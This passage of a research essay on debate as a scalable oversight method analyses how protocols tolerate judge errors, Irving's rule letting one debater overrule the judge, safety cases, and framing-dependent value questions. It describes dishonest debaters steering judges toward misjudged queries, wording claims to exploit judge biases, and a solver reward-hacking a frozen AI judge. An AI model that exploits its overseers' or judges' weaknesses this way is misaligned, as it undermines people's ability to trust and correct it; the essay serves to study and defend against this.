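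This limit counts the queries Bob makes to his own model of the judge, so the number of human verdicts can be smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure. Bob can find any error himself and point to it, so for an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits of the debate. But the outcome depends on those few bits, so a judge who misreads one of them may still pick the wrong winner.

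### Robust plans need only one prover

If a plan M is robust, so that its result survives changes to a share ε of the verdicts, Chen and colleagues can do without Bob. In their simplest protocol:

1. The prover runs M, lists every query and its verdict, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can later reveal any entry but cannot change it.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that M asks exactly these queries and, with these verdicts, reaches the claimed result.
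3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the judge answers those queries. The verifier rejects the result if any verdict differs from the list.

If at most a share ε of the listed verdicts are wrong, the result is right anyway. If more are wrong, the chance that every check misses them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} < e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

and repeating the checks lowers it further. For the 60 supporting studies out of 90, no set of 14 changes can overturn the result. That makes ε about 15.6%, and 13 checks are enough.

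Chen and colleagues require M to be robust on every input. A plan that takes a majority vote fails this test if some other question might split the studies 46 to 44. Li and colleagues' protocol depends only on the answers Alice gives, so it accepts clear majorities and rejects close ones. Alice can also develop her argument as she goes, whereas Chen and colleagues require the plan in advance.

Making plans robust by majority vote, as Chen and colleagues suggest, helps less than it seems to. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses. Changing 51 answers about one clause still reverses the result, and 51 out of 101,000 is about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 when one person judges each clause. The verifier would need almost 4,000 checks, more than the number of clauses. Using 101 wordings instead of 101 people gives the same figures.

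Voting can make wrong verdicts rarer, but it also makes the contract claim more sensitive to them, raising ρ from 1,000 to about 1,980. The claim becomes robust only if it has more support than it needs, as the caffeine claim does. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion into a theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for prover-estimator debate, with many independent pieces of evidence for each judgment. They caution that no number of queries to the judge can establish that the pieces are independent. If a loaded term appears in all of them, they may all hold or all fail.

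### A judge who is wrong 2% of the time

All three protocols assume that the judge gives one fixed answer to each query. Stability gives one guarantee without that assumption, but that guarantee covers the case where the judge answers every leaf query in the tree.

Suppose each leaf verdict is wrong with probability at most ε, for whatever reason. At one split, the parent is wrong only if the wrong subclaims have a total weight of at least 1. Their expected weight is at most ε times the sum of the tᵢ, which is ρε, so the parent is wrong with probability at most ρε. Repeating the argument at each level gives

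$$\Pr(\text{final answer is wrong}) \le \rho^d\,\varepsilon$$

The errors may be correlated, and fatigue or earlier cases may cause them, as long as each verdict's error rate stays below ε.

But with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an error rate of 2% limits the final error only to 128%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the final error below 10%, the judge would have to be wrong on at most 0.16% of leaf queries. The argument can fail completely even when the error rate is below 2%. If the judge were wrong on a fresh random set of 3,375 leaf queries each time, chosen as in the proof of the lower bound, each verdict would have only a 1.6% chance of being wrong, but the final answer would always be wrong.

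Debate follows one path through the tree, so its errors add up differently. Suppose the judge makes random errors on 2% of leaf queries in Li and colleagues' protocol. An honest Alice reaches the bottom with a true answer and loses 2% of runs. A lying Alice reaches it with a false answer at least 1 time in 64, so her chance of losing is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{64} \times 0.98 + \tfrac{63}{64} \times 0.02 = 3.5\%$$

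The developer can still tell them apart by counting losses, but a single loss no longer proves lying, because an honest Alice has a 99.8% chance of losing at least once in 300 runs.

| Rule for rejecting Alice's answer | Judge | Honest Alice rejected | Lying Alice rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loss in 300 runs | Never wrong | 0% | 99% |
| 1 loss in 300 runs | Wrong 2% of the time | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
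| 9 losses in 300 runs | Wrong 2% of the time | 15% | 72% |
| 35 losses in 1,300 runs | Wrong 2% of the time | 5% | 96% |
| 2 losses in 300 runs | Majority of three, each independently wrong 2% of the time | 5% | 96% |

Asking three people about each leaf query gives the same reliability with 900 verdicts instead of 1,300. But the shared framing in the amplification example left the majority wrong about 1% of the time, and at that error rate the two-loss rule would reject an honest Alice about 81% of the time.

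Counting losses also requires the judge's error rate to stay constant. If fatigue raises it from 2% to 3.5%, an honest Alice loses as often as a dishonest one might have lost when the rate was 2%. The developer could track the error rate by mixing in leaf queries with known answers, but reliably distinguishing 2% from 3.5% takes more than a thousand of them.

Chen and colleagues' protocol has the same weakness. The plan's result can stay correct despite some wrong verdicts, but the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. If random errors affect 2% of checks, a verifier that runs 13 checks would reject an honest prover 23% of the time. A verifier that allowed a few mismatches would need more checks to catch dishonest provers.

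### When debaters can steer the errors

An honest debater can lose far more often if the judge's 2% of errors depend on the wording of the query and the opponent knows where they are. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob is supposed to choose the subclaim at random, but a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to one of the roughly 14,600 leaf queries that the judge gets wrong. An honest Alice who answers every leaf query truthfully then loses every run instead of 2% of them.

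Stability gives Alice a defense that she lacks in the contract debate. If she knows the judge's weak spots as well as Bob does, she can concede them. Suppose the judge will reject one of the 60 supporting studies because of its wording. Alice predicts the rejection and claims only 59, which is still a clear majority, and Bob has nothing to attack. Her concession raises ρ from 4 to about 4.2, so the developer has to set the limit slightly higher. She can't concede a history effect this way, because she doesn't know what state the judge will be in.

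The developer can also take the choice away from Bob. The weights depend only on Alice's answers and the agreed rule for combining them, so a program can calculate the weights and make the random draw. Both of Li and colleagues' proofs still hold. If the program has a 2% chance of drawing a misjudged leaf query, an honest Alice again loses 2% of runs. But an honest Bob who knows exactly where the flaw is can no longer go straight to it, and the developer may need hundreds of runs to find what Bob could have shown in one.

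Alice can still steer the argument when the draw is random, because she writes the subclaims. If she lies, false leaf queries must make up at least 1/64 (about 1.6%) of what Bob might draw. If she can word all of them so that the judge accepts them, she never loses. If the judge accepts only false queries that make up 1% of the draw, she still loses at least 1 run in 178. The developer therefore needs a limit on the judge's errors in the worst tree Alice could write.

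In prover-estimator debate, Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the opening reward for a true answer is 1/256 of the final stake, or about 0.4%. If she finds a wording that raises the judge's chance of saying yes by half a percentage point more than Bob expects, she can gain more from that gap than from answering truthfully. Bob can learn to predict such shifts, but he has to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point for every wording she might try.

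Chen and colleagues' prover has the least control over what the judge is asked, since the plan determines the queries and the verifier picks at random which ones to check. If the judge is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the queries, those errors cannot change the plan's result. But the queries may quote material that the prover wrote, as when an AI system drafts a contract and the judge reads its clauses. The prover can then word each clause to exploit the judge's weaknesses before the verifier picks any queries.

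## Systematic errors in unknown places: letting one debater overrule the judge

Stable arguments can tolerate a few wrong verdicts, but debaters may steer the debate toward the questions that the judge gets wrong. In May 2025, Irving proposed giving the opposing debater a limited power to overrule the judge. The developer has to assume that the judge's errors are rare, but doesn't have to know where they are.

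### The rewriting rule

Irving starts from a plan that would give safe answers if the judge made no errors, or only random ones. With a real judge the plan is unsafe, because the judge gets some questions wrong every time and asking again doesn't help. Irving assumes a limit on these systematic errors:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here H(x) is the judge's verdict on question x, and μ is a probability distribution for how often each question comes up. The judge may be very unreliable on some questions as long as those questions are rare. By contrast, the reliability bound that Zhang and colleagues use for human checks must hold for every check.

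Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob picks a set of questions, R, under two rules:

- *Rewrite.* When the debate puts a question from R to the judge, Bob can replace the verdict with any answer he likes.
- *Infrequent.* The questions in R can make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, as measured by μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every rewriting Bob is allowed to make.

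To see why this stops false claims, suppose Alice's claim is false but the judge's errors would lead the plan to accept it. By assumption, those errors fit within Bob's allowance. Bob puts exactly the questions the judge gets wrong in R and corrects each verdict, so the plan rejects the claim.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct verdicts with wrong ones. Alice can therefore lose even when her claim is true, so her loss doesn't show that the claim is false. The developer could hold a second debate in which someone defends the opposite claim under the same rules. At most one of the two claims can survive. If neither does, the developer should report that the debates did not settle the question.

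### One leaf query against nine

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can overrule the judge on two of them. Alice has two ways to argue that caffeine improves learning. One argument depends on a single leaf query about whether a large study is sound. The other needs at least five of nine smaller studies to be sound.

| Argument | Verdicts of "sound" | Rewrites needed to defeat it | Result when Bob has two |
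|---|---|---|---|
| One large study | 1 of 1 | 1 | Alice loses |
| Majority of nine | 9 of 9 | 5 | Alice wins |
| Majority of nine | 7 of 9 | 3 | Alice wins |
| Majority of nine | 6 of 9 | 2 | Alice loses |

The judge's errors and Bob's rewrites can add up. If all nine studies are sound, the judge may wrongly reject two and Bob may reverse two more, which still leaves a majority of five. If only eight are sound, the same errors and rewrites leave four, and Alice loses. To be sure of winning, she needs an argument that still holds when the verdicts on a fraction 2ε of questions are wrong, half because of the judge and half because of Bob.

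Now suppose only four of the nine studies are sound, but the judge wrongly accepts two of the others. Without the rule, Alice would win six to three with a false claim, but the rule lets Bob correct both verdicts, so she loses.

Alice can also protect herself with backup arguments. Suppose she has three separate arguments, each depending on one leaf query that the judge accepts. If Bob has to choose R first, as he does in the version Irving works out in most detail, he can cover only two of them, and Alice uses the third. If she had to choose first, Bob would rewrite the verdict on whichever argument she picked.

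### Bad framings as errors

Since the wording is part of the query, if a framing misleads the judge, that counts as an error on that query. The judge may still answer correctly when the same content is worded differently.

In the contract example, letting Alice choose the wording was dangerous because she might find one that made the judge accept a harmful clause. Bob can now put that query in R and restore the correct verdict.

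The rule doesn't help an honest Alice when Bob exploits the wording. Her true claim that all 1,000 clauses are harmless needs 1,000 favorable verdicts, and the rule lets Bob reverse one of them without even using a loaded wording. But the second debate, in which Bob has to defend the claim that some clause is harmful, limits the damage. Suppose each clause has two wordings and the judge errs on ten of the 2,000 queries. If ε is 0.5%, Alice can reverse all ten wrong verdicts. Both claims then fail, so the developer learns that the question is unsettled instead of concluding that the contract is harmful.

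The rule can also encourage plain wording. Suppose each plainly worded query makes up 0.1% of μ and each oddly worded one 0.001%. With ε at 0.2%, Bob can overrule the judge on two plain queries or 200 odd ones. Alice's argument from nine sound studies therefore survives if she words the queries plainly but fails if she words them oddly.

A bias that misleads the judge under nine wordings of the same question counts as nine errors. If such errors exceed ε in total, Irving's assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

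### Which questions count

The choice of μ determines how much power Bob has. If μ describes the questions people ordinarily receive, a query about clause 417 of one particular contract has almost no weight. The combined weight of all the queries in a debate may then be at most ε, which would let Bob change every verdict and defeat any claim.

If μ describes the leaf queries that trained debaters produce, the limit on Bob's rewrites is more meaningful. But the judge then has to be right on all but a fraction ε of those queries, and a developer can't establish that by testing the judge on ordinary questions. If the developer measures the judge's errors on ordinary questions but Bob's allowance on debate queries, Bob may have too few rewrites to correct the errors, and false claims can win again.

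In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show how far training a solver can shift a judge's error rate. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the judge was frozen, its new errors came from changes in the solutions it assessed.

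Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. These results come from an AI judge, but they suggest that a developer should measure ε again as training proceeds. A power to overrule verdicts would not have protected an honest solver from a critic that exploited the judge's preference for length.

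Even the distribution of debate queries may leave Bob too strong. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program eventually halts. In a debate about one program, only the oracle's answers about a tiny fraction of all programs matter, so Bob can change all of those answers. Alice then can't win unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

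The same thing can happen with human judges. Suppose trained debaters debate 10,000 questions, each with nine leaf queries. An ε of 0.2% lets Bob rewrite 180 of the 90,000 verdicts, far more than the nine in any one debate. Irving's reply did not address the halting example.

One way to limit Bob is to measure errors within each debate. Chen and colleagues do something similar for robust plans by counting wrong verdicts as a share of the verdicts the plan uses. If ε is about 22%, Bob then gets two rewrites across the nine leaf queries. But this assumes the judge is right on at least seven of the nine in every debate, including debates that a dishonest debater has steered. That is a much stronger assumption than that the judge is right on 99.8% of all queries.

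Another way is to make Bob choose R before he sees the questions. His 180 rewrites then have to cover all 10,000 debates. Defeating an argument from nine sound studies takes five wrong verdicts, so Bob's 180 rewrites and the judge's 180 errors could defeat at most 72 such arguments. False claims still lose, since R can contain every error the judge makes, whatever the question. But Bob has to find all those errors in advance, which is difficult.

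### A frozen copy of Bob

Nobody can write down R in full. Even for queries of 300 bits, about 40 characters, R would need a separate yes or no for more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Irving therefore borrows an idea from cross-examination and uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to represent R:

1. The debaters see the question.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob. Anyone can show this copy, Cliff, a query and ask whether Bob may rewrite the verdict. Cliff restarts from the same saved state each time, so earlier queries can't affect the answer.
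3. The developer draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff marks no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob hold the debate. Whenever Cliff marks a query, Bob can set the verdict.

The check in step 3 takes no human time, because only Cliff has to answer. In 50,000 samples, a Cliff who marks 0.2% of questions would mark about 100 and one who marks 0.3% would mark about 150, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. The saved copy also stops Bob from deciding, after seeing an inconvenient verdict, that he needs to overrule it.

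Irving considers the device incomplete because Cliff has to work out a lot before the debate starts. Cliff may not recognize a misleading leaf query until Alice has split her claim several times and Bob has studied the parts. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how.

The obstacle is that different branches can send the judge the same query. Suppose two branches both ask whether a sample of 40 people is large enough. If the copy of Bob saved in one branch marks this query and the copy in the other doesn't, the query may get two different answers, even if Bob's allowance is divided between the branches.

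The device would also be hard to test with human debaters. AISI points out that cross-examination needs snapshots, which experimenters can't fully reproduce with human participants.

Limits on computing power also restrict Bob to sets of errors that he can describe efficiently. "Clauses where the query mentions past disputes" is a simple description, but 180 unrelated errors may not have one. The rule may therefore work better against framing effects with a clear pattern than against a judge's scattered errors. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee remains, but he isn't confident.

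A month later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed protection against systematic human error among the features they wanted to add to prover-estimator debate.

### Choosing ε without an answer key

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions developers want to ask a judge have no known answers to check the verdicts against. Irving gave two replies.

The first was that more resources sometimes produce better answers. If the developer knows μ, which Irving concedes is hard, a team of experts with plenty of time can recheck a random sample of the judge's verdicts. To show with 95% confidence that the judge is wrong on at most 0.2% of questions, the team would have to check about 1,500 verdicts and find no errors. But the team can't find errors it shares with the judge. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes human biases as highly correlated across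 judges and time, so the missed errors may include many of the systematic ones.

Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until debates stop making progress on the intended task, such as AI safety research, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance that still leaves debate useful, but the judge's error rate may be higher. If debate is useful only up to an ε of 0.5% and the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, false claims can win without any sign that something has gone wrong.

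### Errors that belong to no query

History effects fall outside this model because R is a set of queries. Suppose a judge is reliable for most of the day but gets many questions wrong in the last hour. Cliff sees only the text of a query, so he can't tell whether the verdict will come from a fresh judge or a tired one. To cover the last hour, he would have to mark nearly every query, far more than ε allows.

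Adding the time of day to the query brings these errors back into the model. But if an eighth of all verdicts come from the last hour and most of those are wrong, ε has to be close to 12.5%. In the example with 1,000 questions, Bob would get about 125 rewrites instead of two. Irving leaves errors in known places to other methods, and here the developer could stop collecting verdicts an hour earlier.

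Roger Dearnaley, who raised the problem of tired and stressed judges in a comment on Irving's post, suggests having AI systems study human errors and correct for them. He acknowledges that this requires a system already aligned enough to do the research well.

### The judge in a safety case

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that debate training can make the agent honest most of the time, that continued training will keep it honest, and that the few remaining errors can't cause a disaster in a sufficiently restricted setting.

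The argument by Buhl and colleagues depends on what they call "good human input", meaning that the human judge rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. Because a model would imitate the judge during training, Buhl and colleagues need limits on both the judge's systematic errors and the model's systematic errors in imitating the judge.

These errors can add up. If the person is wrong on 0.2% of questions and the model misrepresents the person on another 0.3%, Bob needs an allowance of 0.5% to correct them all. In the earlier example, that gives him five rewrites, enough to defeat even the argument from nine sound studies.

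Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to estimate the person's errors. In mathematics, experimenters can compare verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to other fields. In those fields, experimenters can look for known biases, but they would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments from their safety case sketch, partly because they expect less bias on technical questions. They still expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they mention letting debaters block certain claims as a possible improvement.

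A reader of UK AISI's online version asked why anyone would need debate if human input were already good. The reply was that debate only needs human input to be good on easier questions than those direct supervision would involve. The judge assesses one small subclaim, with help from criticisms a person might not have thought of.

Wei Dai also worried there that debaters might ask a judge something the judge has never considered, and that a sound answer could take a long time and a lot of philosophical reasoning. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when debates move too far from questions on which people are usually right. He compared this to using Newtonian physics while knowing roughly where it stops working. Wei Dai replied that nobody can formally say where current philosophical theories stop working, and that relying on them could be disastrous if an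 adversary were looking for places where they fail.

The safety case tries to account for such an adversary by assuming that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. UK AISI's research agenda explains that standard learning theory treats a system's failures as random, whereas an advanced AI system might choose where to fail.

More recently, researchers have treated the judge's inconsistency as a central problem, but they have not solved it. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and other UK AISI researchers founded in 2026 with members of the research group Timaeus, aims to prove guarantees for methods such as debate under stated assumptions about training. It says its research programs could all fail. Neither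 UK AISI nor Resolution appears to have published a complete version of the rewriting protocol.

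## When two framings give different answers and neither is a mistake

Protocols that tolerate errors by the judge, such as Irving's rewriting rule, assume that there is a correct verdict. On a question of value, there may not be one. The contract example assumed that a clause is harmless if it led to disputes in 3 of 100 similar contracts, so a judge who rejected it under the unfavorable wording had made an error. But the contract doesn't specify how much risk the client should accept. A judge could reasonably think both that three disputes are too many and that 97 contracts without a dispute are reassuring.

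Consider a city with a bus route that serves 400 people who can't drive. For the same money, the city could cut five minutes from the daily trip of 12,000 commuters. The judge knows all this and receives one of two queries:

- *Bus wording:* Should the city take away the only transport 400 people have, so that commuters arrive five minutes sooner?
- *Commuter wording:* Should the city make 12,000 people travel five minutes longer every day, to keep a bus that 400 people use?

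Suppose a judge answers no to two differently worded questions about whether to keep a route, so that one answer keeps it and the other closes it. The judge has the facts right and may stand by either answer. The debate theorems still apply, but they guarantee only the answer that follows from the wording the judge sees. To guarantee more, a developer has to specify which answer counts as correct.

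### Three definitions of the correct answer

Economists faced this problem when they tried to infer what is good for people from choices that depend on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. Under weak assumptions this ranking contains no cycles, and any criterion that draws more distinctions sometimes overrules a choice. In a 2008 model of choice with frames, Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein collect every option that a person picks under at least one frame. For the bus route, these include both keeping it and closing it.

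Applied to a judge, this gives a *unanimity* target. Let W be the set of admissible wordings and O(w) the judge's choice under wording w:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{keep} & \text{if } \mathcal{O}(w) = \text{keep for every } w \in W \\ \text{close} & \text{if } \mathcal{O}(w) = \text{close for every } w \in W \\ \text{unsettled} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unanimity leaves the bus route unsettled, but it can still rule out bad options. For example, if the city could also close the route and spend the money on repainting stations, the judge would prefer the shorter trips under either wording, so repainting is ruled out.

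The weak point is W, the list of wordings. Adding a wording can turn a settled answer into an unsettled one but never the reverse, so a long list leaves few value questions settled. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion does not settle every comparison and leave room for refinements. Setting aside verdicts from judges who misunderstood the query would be one refinement, but it wouldn't help here because the judge understood both wordings.

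*Averaging* over wordings almost always gives an answer. Suppose the judge chooses to keep the route 90% of the time under the bus wording and 20% of the time under the commuter wording. If the bus wording has weight a, the average favors keeping the route when

$$0.9a + 0.2(1-a) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when } a > \tfrac{3}{7}$$

With equal weights, the average is 55% and the route stays open. If someone adds a second version of the commuter wording and gives all three equal weight, the average falls to 43% and the route closes. Stochastic debate can target the weighted average, since drawing a wording at random for each verdict gives every question a fixed probability of yes. But the theory provides no way to choose the weights.

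Averaging over wordings can also give different answers depending on whether it is applied to the whole claim or to the subclaims it is decomposed into. Suppose the route should stay if and only if the city owes these 400 people transport and a bus is a better way to provide it than taxi vouchers. The judge accepts both subclaims under one wording, only the duty subclaim under a second, and only the bus subclaim under a third. Each subclaim passes under two of the three wordings, so a debate that takes the majority on each subclaim keeps the route. Both pass together under only one wording, so a debate that takes the majority on the whole claim closes it.

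The remaining possibility is *reflection*, in which the judge sees both queries and both answers, and we take whatever the judge then endorses. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) supplies the philosophical premise, assuming that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would prefer if they deliberated fully and reasoned without error.

| Target | Answer on the bus route | Silent when | Depends arbitrarily on |
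|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Unsettled | Two admissible wordings disagree | Which wordings are admissible |
| Averaging | Keep or close | The average is exactly one half | The weights, and whether the average covers the claim or its parts |
| Reflection | Whatever the judge decides after seeing both | The judge stands by both answers | How the judge meets the conflict |

### What people do when they see the conflict

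Reflection is the only one of these targets that an experiment can partly test. Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They presented the same gamble in several forms, such as two chances in a row and a single chance with the combined odds. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change one choice, both or neither.

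Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, 46.0% of these confrontations led to a consistent pair of choices. The same students changed their answers only 1.9% of the time when the pair already agreed, so the invitation to reconsider had little effect by itself. Over the two sessions, the rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and it had not leveled off after eight rounds.

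One kind of inconsistency did not shrink. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option, at a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that for some people this may be a real preference.

When the students revised their answers, 45.7% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for consistency, but they differ for a judge, because correcting a mistake recovers a view the judge already had, while a changed desire may be a product of the procedure.

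If reflection uncovers a stable view, a person who reflects on the same choice in two sessions should choose the same way both times. Students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions made matching choices 72.5% of the time before reflection and 77.7% after it. Their choices were more consistent after reflection, but more than a fifth still differed between sessions.

Moral judgments resemble the bus route more than gambles do. *Fallible but improvable* reports an experiment in which 1,313 people rated pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs, counting differences of as little as one point. When they rated the cases again, they fully resolved 46% of the conflicts, narrowed 17%, left 30% unchanged and widened 7%. People who saw the two cases on separate screens resolved 38%, and people who saw them side by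 side resolved 52%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on seeing the cases together. Some people acknowledged that their answers were inconsistent but did not change them.

The share of conflicts that people resolve also depends on the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. According to Benjamin and colleagues' review, when a choice then broke a rule the person had picked, people changed the choice 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13%, did both 3% and left the conflict in place 37%. This suggests that many violations are mistakes.

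*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified design. The experiment left out the absurd rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck had listed next to the sensible ones, used more neutral language and let people reconsider every choice. About 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and rejected the rule. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's own data. For just two of the six standard rules, people were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to notice when they break the more complicated rules.

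Pressure to look consistent may raise the rate of revision, and confusion may lower it. Asking the judge to reflect is also another query, and its framing can affect the answer.

People who see both framings may not favor either one. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that presented a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both, the share who took the risk was between the shares for the separate framings, which doesn't show that either framing was wrong.

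Conflicts between factual beliefs are easier to resolve. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, asked people whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Across four sets of questions like this, 20.5% of people contradicted themselves when the specific question came first and 8% when it came last. Of those who chose to revise an answer after seeing them all, 69.9% picked one that was responsible for a contradiction. They could also have looked up whether whales have hair, whereas the judge of the bus route has no comparable fact to look up.

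### Reflection that ends in different places

Even with unlimited time and patience, a judge might give different answers depending on the order in which they considered the options. Some philosophers hold that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed, including about what each possible life is like from the inside. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) objected that nobody can take in all those experiences at once, and that if you have them one after another, the earlier ones change how you respond to the later ones.

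The bus judge could spend a month with the passengers and then a month with the commuters. After a month with the passengers, five minutes of extra travel might seem trivial. If the judge spent the first month with the commuters instead, they might already be thinking in totals when they met the passengers, and see 400 people as a small number. Both versions of the judge have had the same experiences, and both may be sincere and well informed. Market making has the same difficulty when the order of arguments affects where the judge's belief settles.

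One reply is to keep only the conclusions the judge would reach in every order. This applies the unanimity rule to orders of reflection instead of wordings, and it gives no answer about the bus route for the same reason. Another is to imagine that the judge forgets each experience before the next and recalls them all together at the end. That removes the order, but it is hard to see why a person who suddenly recalls so many experiences at once should have special authority.

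Benjamin and colleagues make a more modest claim, which requires only that choices improve as conditions move closer to the ideal, not that they reach a perfect end point. They concede that a partial improvement can sometimes make things worse, but they are somewhat reassured that they saw no reversals of direction as the rounds went on. Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be nothing that makes one idealized version of a person the right one to obey, and that at some point the person has to decide which version to trust. A city council can make that decision, but a training procedure that needs a verdict on every debate has to build it into its rules.

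Debate makes path dependence more serious because the debaters choose the path. Irving and colleagues expect the best debaters to use strategies that influence the judge's confirmation bias. They think this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They also ask whether debate could talk people out of wrong moral sentiments, and suggest testing how the bias in people's answers changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. That test requires the experimenter to know already which answers are biased. For the bus route, an experimenter could measure whether longer debates change judges' answers, but not whether the changes bring judges closer to the right answer.

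### Winning with "unsettled"

Suppose Alice says that the city should keep the route, and Bob responds only by showing that the judge's verdict reverses under the commuter wording. Under unanimity, he has refuted the claim that the answer is settled, though he hasn't shown that the route should close. Under averaging, he has only pointed out one of the verdicts being averaged. Under reflection, the judge still has to decide after considering both wordings, and may side with Alice.

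The original debate proposal allows an answer like Bob's. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that the judge can compare with every advantage of Alaska.

Irving and colleagues also give a version with exact rules. Two debaters have 100 moves to settle who wins a long game. Alice says the game will take too long to resolve in that time. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was decidable. If he doesn't, Alice's admission of ignorance was justified.

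A debate about framing could work the same way. The question is "unsettled" if two admissible wordings get opposite verdicts, so Alice can prove this by naming them. It is "settled in favor of keeping the route" if every admissible wording gets that verdict, so Bob can refute this with one exception. The first is a "there is" claim and the second is a "for every" claim, and debate handles both forms well. With a fixed oracle and an agreed list of wordings, the judge needs to answer at most two queries.

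This would be harder with real judges, because someone who has just answered the bus wording may adjust their answer to the commuter wording. Different people should therefore answer each wording. But people also disagree when they read the same wording, so one pair of opposite verdicts proves little. The developer has to compare rates across many people.

Letting debaters choose the wording freely is a bigger danger. If they can find a rewording that reverses the judge's answer to almost any question, "unsettled" almost always wins and debate becomes useless. Irving and colleagues describe this as a problem of balancing definite answers against admissions of ignorance, and a developer can only partly measure that balance. The developer would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often to be helpful, but might not notice if a debater gave a definite answer when it should have admitted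 ignorance and its opponent could not win by pointing that out.

The opponent therefore needs ways to challenge a claimed reversal. It can show that the second wording adds or omits a fact, which makes it a different question. If the commuter wording left out that the passengers can't drive, its verdict would not count as a reversal. The opponent can also present both wordings to new judges, in both orders, and show that the judges settle on the same answer. The experiments on gambles and moral cases suggest that this would resolve many conflicts and leave many others, though those experiments did not involve debaters who wanted a particular result.

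The reward for "unsettled" also affects how often debaters give definite answers. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a successful "unsettled" 0.6. A debater who can always produce a reversal will then give a definite answer only when it has more than a 60% chance of winning. A lower reward would produce more definite answers, including some that win only because of their wording. Irving and colleagues also suggest that the judge punish misleading behavior that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. That would discourage a debater from hiding the passengers or the commuters, but the judge would still have to decide which group matters more.

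### Whether debate has to solve this

People who discussed the safety case by Buhl and colleagues disagreed about whether questions of value are debate's problem at all.

One side distinguishes questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer until people deliberate about what they want. On this view, debate is a method for the first kind, which will come up in technical subjects before anyone needs help with philosophy. Ethics is the second kind. Choosing a bad way to deliberate could waste most of the value of the future, but improving the debate protocol would not prevent that.

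The other side doubts that the two can be kept apart while debaters are training against human judges. People easily accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Schools of philosophers remain confident in opposite positions. If people make progress anyway, they may do so through a slow, fragile process that would not survive systems trained to win their agreement.

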